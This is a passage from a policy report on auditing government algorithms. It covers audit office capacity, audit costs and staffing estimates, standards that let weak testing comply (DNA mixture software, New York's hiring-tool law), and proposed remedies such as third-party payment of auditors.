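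The review is exploratory and incomplete. It describes the Dutch audit office's 2021 study of algorithms in government but omits the office's audit of nine algorithms a year later, which went considerably further. Its overall account still matches the cases in this report, where national audit offices mostly examined controls.

In a survey cited by Genaro-Moya and colleagues, EU audit offices named several obstacles: a lack of technical and business analysis skills, legal and data protection duties, the number of disciplines involved and tight budgets. Recruitment is hard for the whole public sector. Genaro-Moya and colleagues report that in the United States, less than 1% of graduates specialising in AI chose a government job over universities or companies.

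Some audit offices already have part of the expertise they need to audit AI, because they use it in their own work. Since 2017 Brazil's audit court has run a program called Alice that looks for irregularities in public tenders, and the Philippine audit office has a system that picks out unusual transactions among millions. The people who maintain these tools deal with false alarms and bad data. They could apply much of that experience to auditing a ministry's fraud model, if their managers gave them the time.

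### Regulators that seldom audit

Data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms, but Zaccour and colleagues note that they may lack the resources and typically choose other kinds of investigation. Zaccour and colleagues give no staffing figures, so it is unclear how far this reflects a shortage of staff rather than a preference for other methods.

A preference for legal rulings over measuring errors would make some sense. The Dutch authority's ruling that DUO had no valid legal basis for processing students' data answered a legal question, which a regulator can often settle without an error rate. Such a ruling also carries more force than most auditors' recommendations. But this approach works best when the fault is in a rule, as it was at DUO. If a model's rules are lawful but it is wrong too often, someone has to count its mistakes to show that.

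Desk reviews are another cheap option. Australia's information commissioner, whose office also regulates privacy, used one to check whether 23 agencies had disclosed their automated decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, the office read the agencies' websites, AI transparency statements and other published material in October 2025. A small team can cover 23 agencies this way, but could not if it had to read case files. The results cover only what agencies chose to publish.

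### What an audit costs

Few prices for these audits have been published, and the two clearest are Australian. The Australian National Audit Office spent about A$892,944 on its audit of AI at the tax office. The report lists ten team members but not how long each worked. They examined arrangements across the whole tax office and looked more closely at 14 recently deployed models and the models used for work-related expense claims. The employment department paid Deloitte about A$342,000, after the refund, to review the penalties system alone, which took roughly half a year. Neither price included testing a sample of decisions.

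Staff-years are easier to compare than prices. Canada's federal audit office planned for 750 staff and a budget of C$136.2 million in 2025–26, or about C$181,600 per person including overheads. If a staff-year at the Australian office costs around A$200,000, the tax office audit took about four and a half staff-years.

Nobody has published a similar figure for an outcome audit of a government system in these cases, so the following budget is a guess based on the audit of housing benefit refusals described earlier. That audit needed 860 files to compare two groups of applicants.

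| Task | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| Arrange access, then obtain and clean the data | 0.5 |
| Work out the legal criteria | 0.25 |
| Read 860 files at an hour each | 0.5 |
| Have a second person decide the same cases independently | 0.5 |
| Analyse the results | 0.25 |
| Trace the causes of the errors | 0.5 |
| Manage the audit, write the report and answer the agency's objections | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 |

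Suppose that Canada wanted to examine all its high-risk federal systems once every three years. The number of such systems is unknown, but the federal register lists about 160 AI systems in production. If the share that is high-risk matches the American share of high-impact systems (12.3%), about 20 of them are high-risk. Doubling that number allows for systems that departments have classed too low. Adding another 20 for simple rule-based software, which the register largely leaves out, brings the total to about 60.

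The number of auditors needed is the number of systems, multiplied by the staff-years per audit and divided by the three years in the cycle:

60 × 3 ÷ 3 = 60 people

That is 8% of the Canadian office's planned staff, or about C$10.9 million a year at the office's average cost. Both main assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the next table shows the result when each is halved or doubled.

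| Systems to examine | 1.5 staff-years per audit | 3 staff-years per audit | 6 staff-years per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 people (2%) | 30 people (4%) | 60 people (8%) |
| 60 | 30 people (4%) | 60 people (8%) | 120 people (16%) |
| 120 | 60 people (8%) | 120 people (16%) | 240 people (32%) |

At the low end, an office could manage by rearranging its work, but at the high end it would need a new division and a larger budget. Even in the middle case, the auditors would produce 20 reports a year, while the whole office planned at least 25 performance audits. Parliament's committees would also need time to read the reports.

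Most of these people would not need to be AI experts. In the middle case, preparing and analysing the data takes three-quarters of a staff-year per audit, or 15 people for 20 audits. Most of the others would be people who know benefit or immigration law and can decide a case from the file, and some of them could be retired caseworkers. The shortage of AI specialists that audit offices report is real, but it explains the lack of outcome audits less well than one might expect.

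Under the same assumptions, auditing the 445 uses that American agencies have labelled high-impact would take 445 people, though some of those uses are not yet in operation. The GAO could share the work with the inspectors general, whose offices have been losing staff.

### Audits that comply without testing much

More money could also pay for more audits that test very little, and audit offices' own record gives some reason to worry about this. IDI's *Increased focus on quality is needed to enable effective audit practices* reports that 97% of surveyed offices say they have adopted the international auditing standards in some form. But when assessors read the audit files of a sample of offices, only 16% of those offices met the benchmark for carrying out compliance audits, which check whether an agency has followed the rules. Some may have improved since they were assessed. In the survey,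 41% of offices chose whom to audit for compliance without a documented risk assessment.

A study of software used in American criminal cases shows how a standard can permit this. When a swab from a crime scene contains several people's DNA, a laboratory can use a program to compare the mixture with a suspect's profile. An analyst enters both, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if they did not. The prosecution may present this number in court.

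Each laboratory must test the program before using it on real cases. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what the tests must include. Their main purpose is to establish which kinds of samples the laboratory can use the program on reliably. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the program's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard, line by line, with five test reports from four laboratories, including two from one laboratory in New York. Where the wording was ambiguous, they took the most permissive reading, and on that reading all five reports could pass. No laboratory used the errors it had found to rule out any kind of sample.

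| What the standard is meant to achieve | What a laboratory did in a report that could still comply |
|---|---|
| Test the program together with the analyst who uses it | Two laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Set acceptable error rates in advance | One found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the program had performed "as expected", without having stated a limit |
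| Test enough samples | One checked whether repeated runs agreed using a single four-person mixture, while another used eight mixtures |
| Set limits on use | One responded to false negatives by advising analysts to be cautious |

Using the true number of contributors removes one of the main sources of error. In the New York laboratory's own tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures.

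The wording of the standard makes this possible. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but the standard doesn't specify how much testing either requires. It calls for enough samples without specifying how many that is. It also doesn't clearly require the laboratory to do the work itself, and some of the reports carry the copyright of the program's developer.

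The five reports support only limited conclusions. Only one claims to comply with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard, so the study shows what the standard would accept rather than how laboratories have exploited it. Around 90 American laboratories use the program, and most have not published their tests. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them expertise and may make them more critical of it. The laboratories tested software they use themselves, so the tests are closer to self-assessments than to independent audits. But judges do rely on compliance, and in one federal case the court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

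Researchers have found similar problems with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Jin and colleagues summarise two: companies have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers a tool, and an audit can satisfy the law while examining only part of the possible bias.

More money would not have fixed either set of rules. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do each task, the minimum amount of work and the intermediate steps. They also want people other than the intended users to help write it, since users tend to ask for flexibility. For the housing benefit model, such a rule might require an outside auditor to redecide at least 300 randomly chosen refusals, and require the agency to stop using the model if more than a set share were wrong. The agency could still dispute the threshold, but writing that it had considered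 accuracy would not be enough to comply.

### Three proposed remedies

The first proposal is to accredit auditors, so that only people who have shown they are competent may do the work. This would keep out some unqualified firms, but there is little evidence that it would improve audits. 97% of audit offices have adopted standards but only 16% met the benchmark, which suggests that formal recognition isn't enough. Deloitte could presumably have got accredited easily, and its report still cited works that did not exist. Accreditation would probably help more if the accrediting body regularly repeated parts of finished audits and could withdraw its approval.

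Another idea is to reserve a fixed share of each programme's budget for audits. None of the seven cases had such a rule, so they provide no direct evidence for it. The share could be tiny. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and 0.1% of that, A$1.7 million, would have paid for nearly two audits at the price of the tax office audit. But a share is hard to calculate when nobody knows what a system costs, as with the British model for benefit advances. And if the agency controls the reserved money, it can still choose a lenient auditor and a question that is unlikely to expose problems.

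Paying auditors through a third party is meant to keep them from favoring the organizations they audit, and it has the best evidence, although from a different field. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated by other technicians. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

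The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid. It is also easier to remeasure a smokestack's emissions than to recheck a benefit decision. But a government could copy most of the design. Agencies would pay into a pool, the national audit office would assign the auditors, and a second team would redecide a sample of the cases the auditors had judged.
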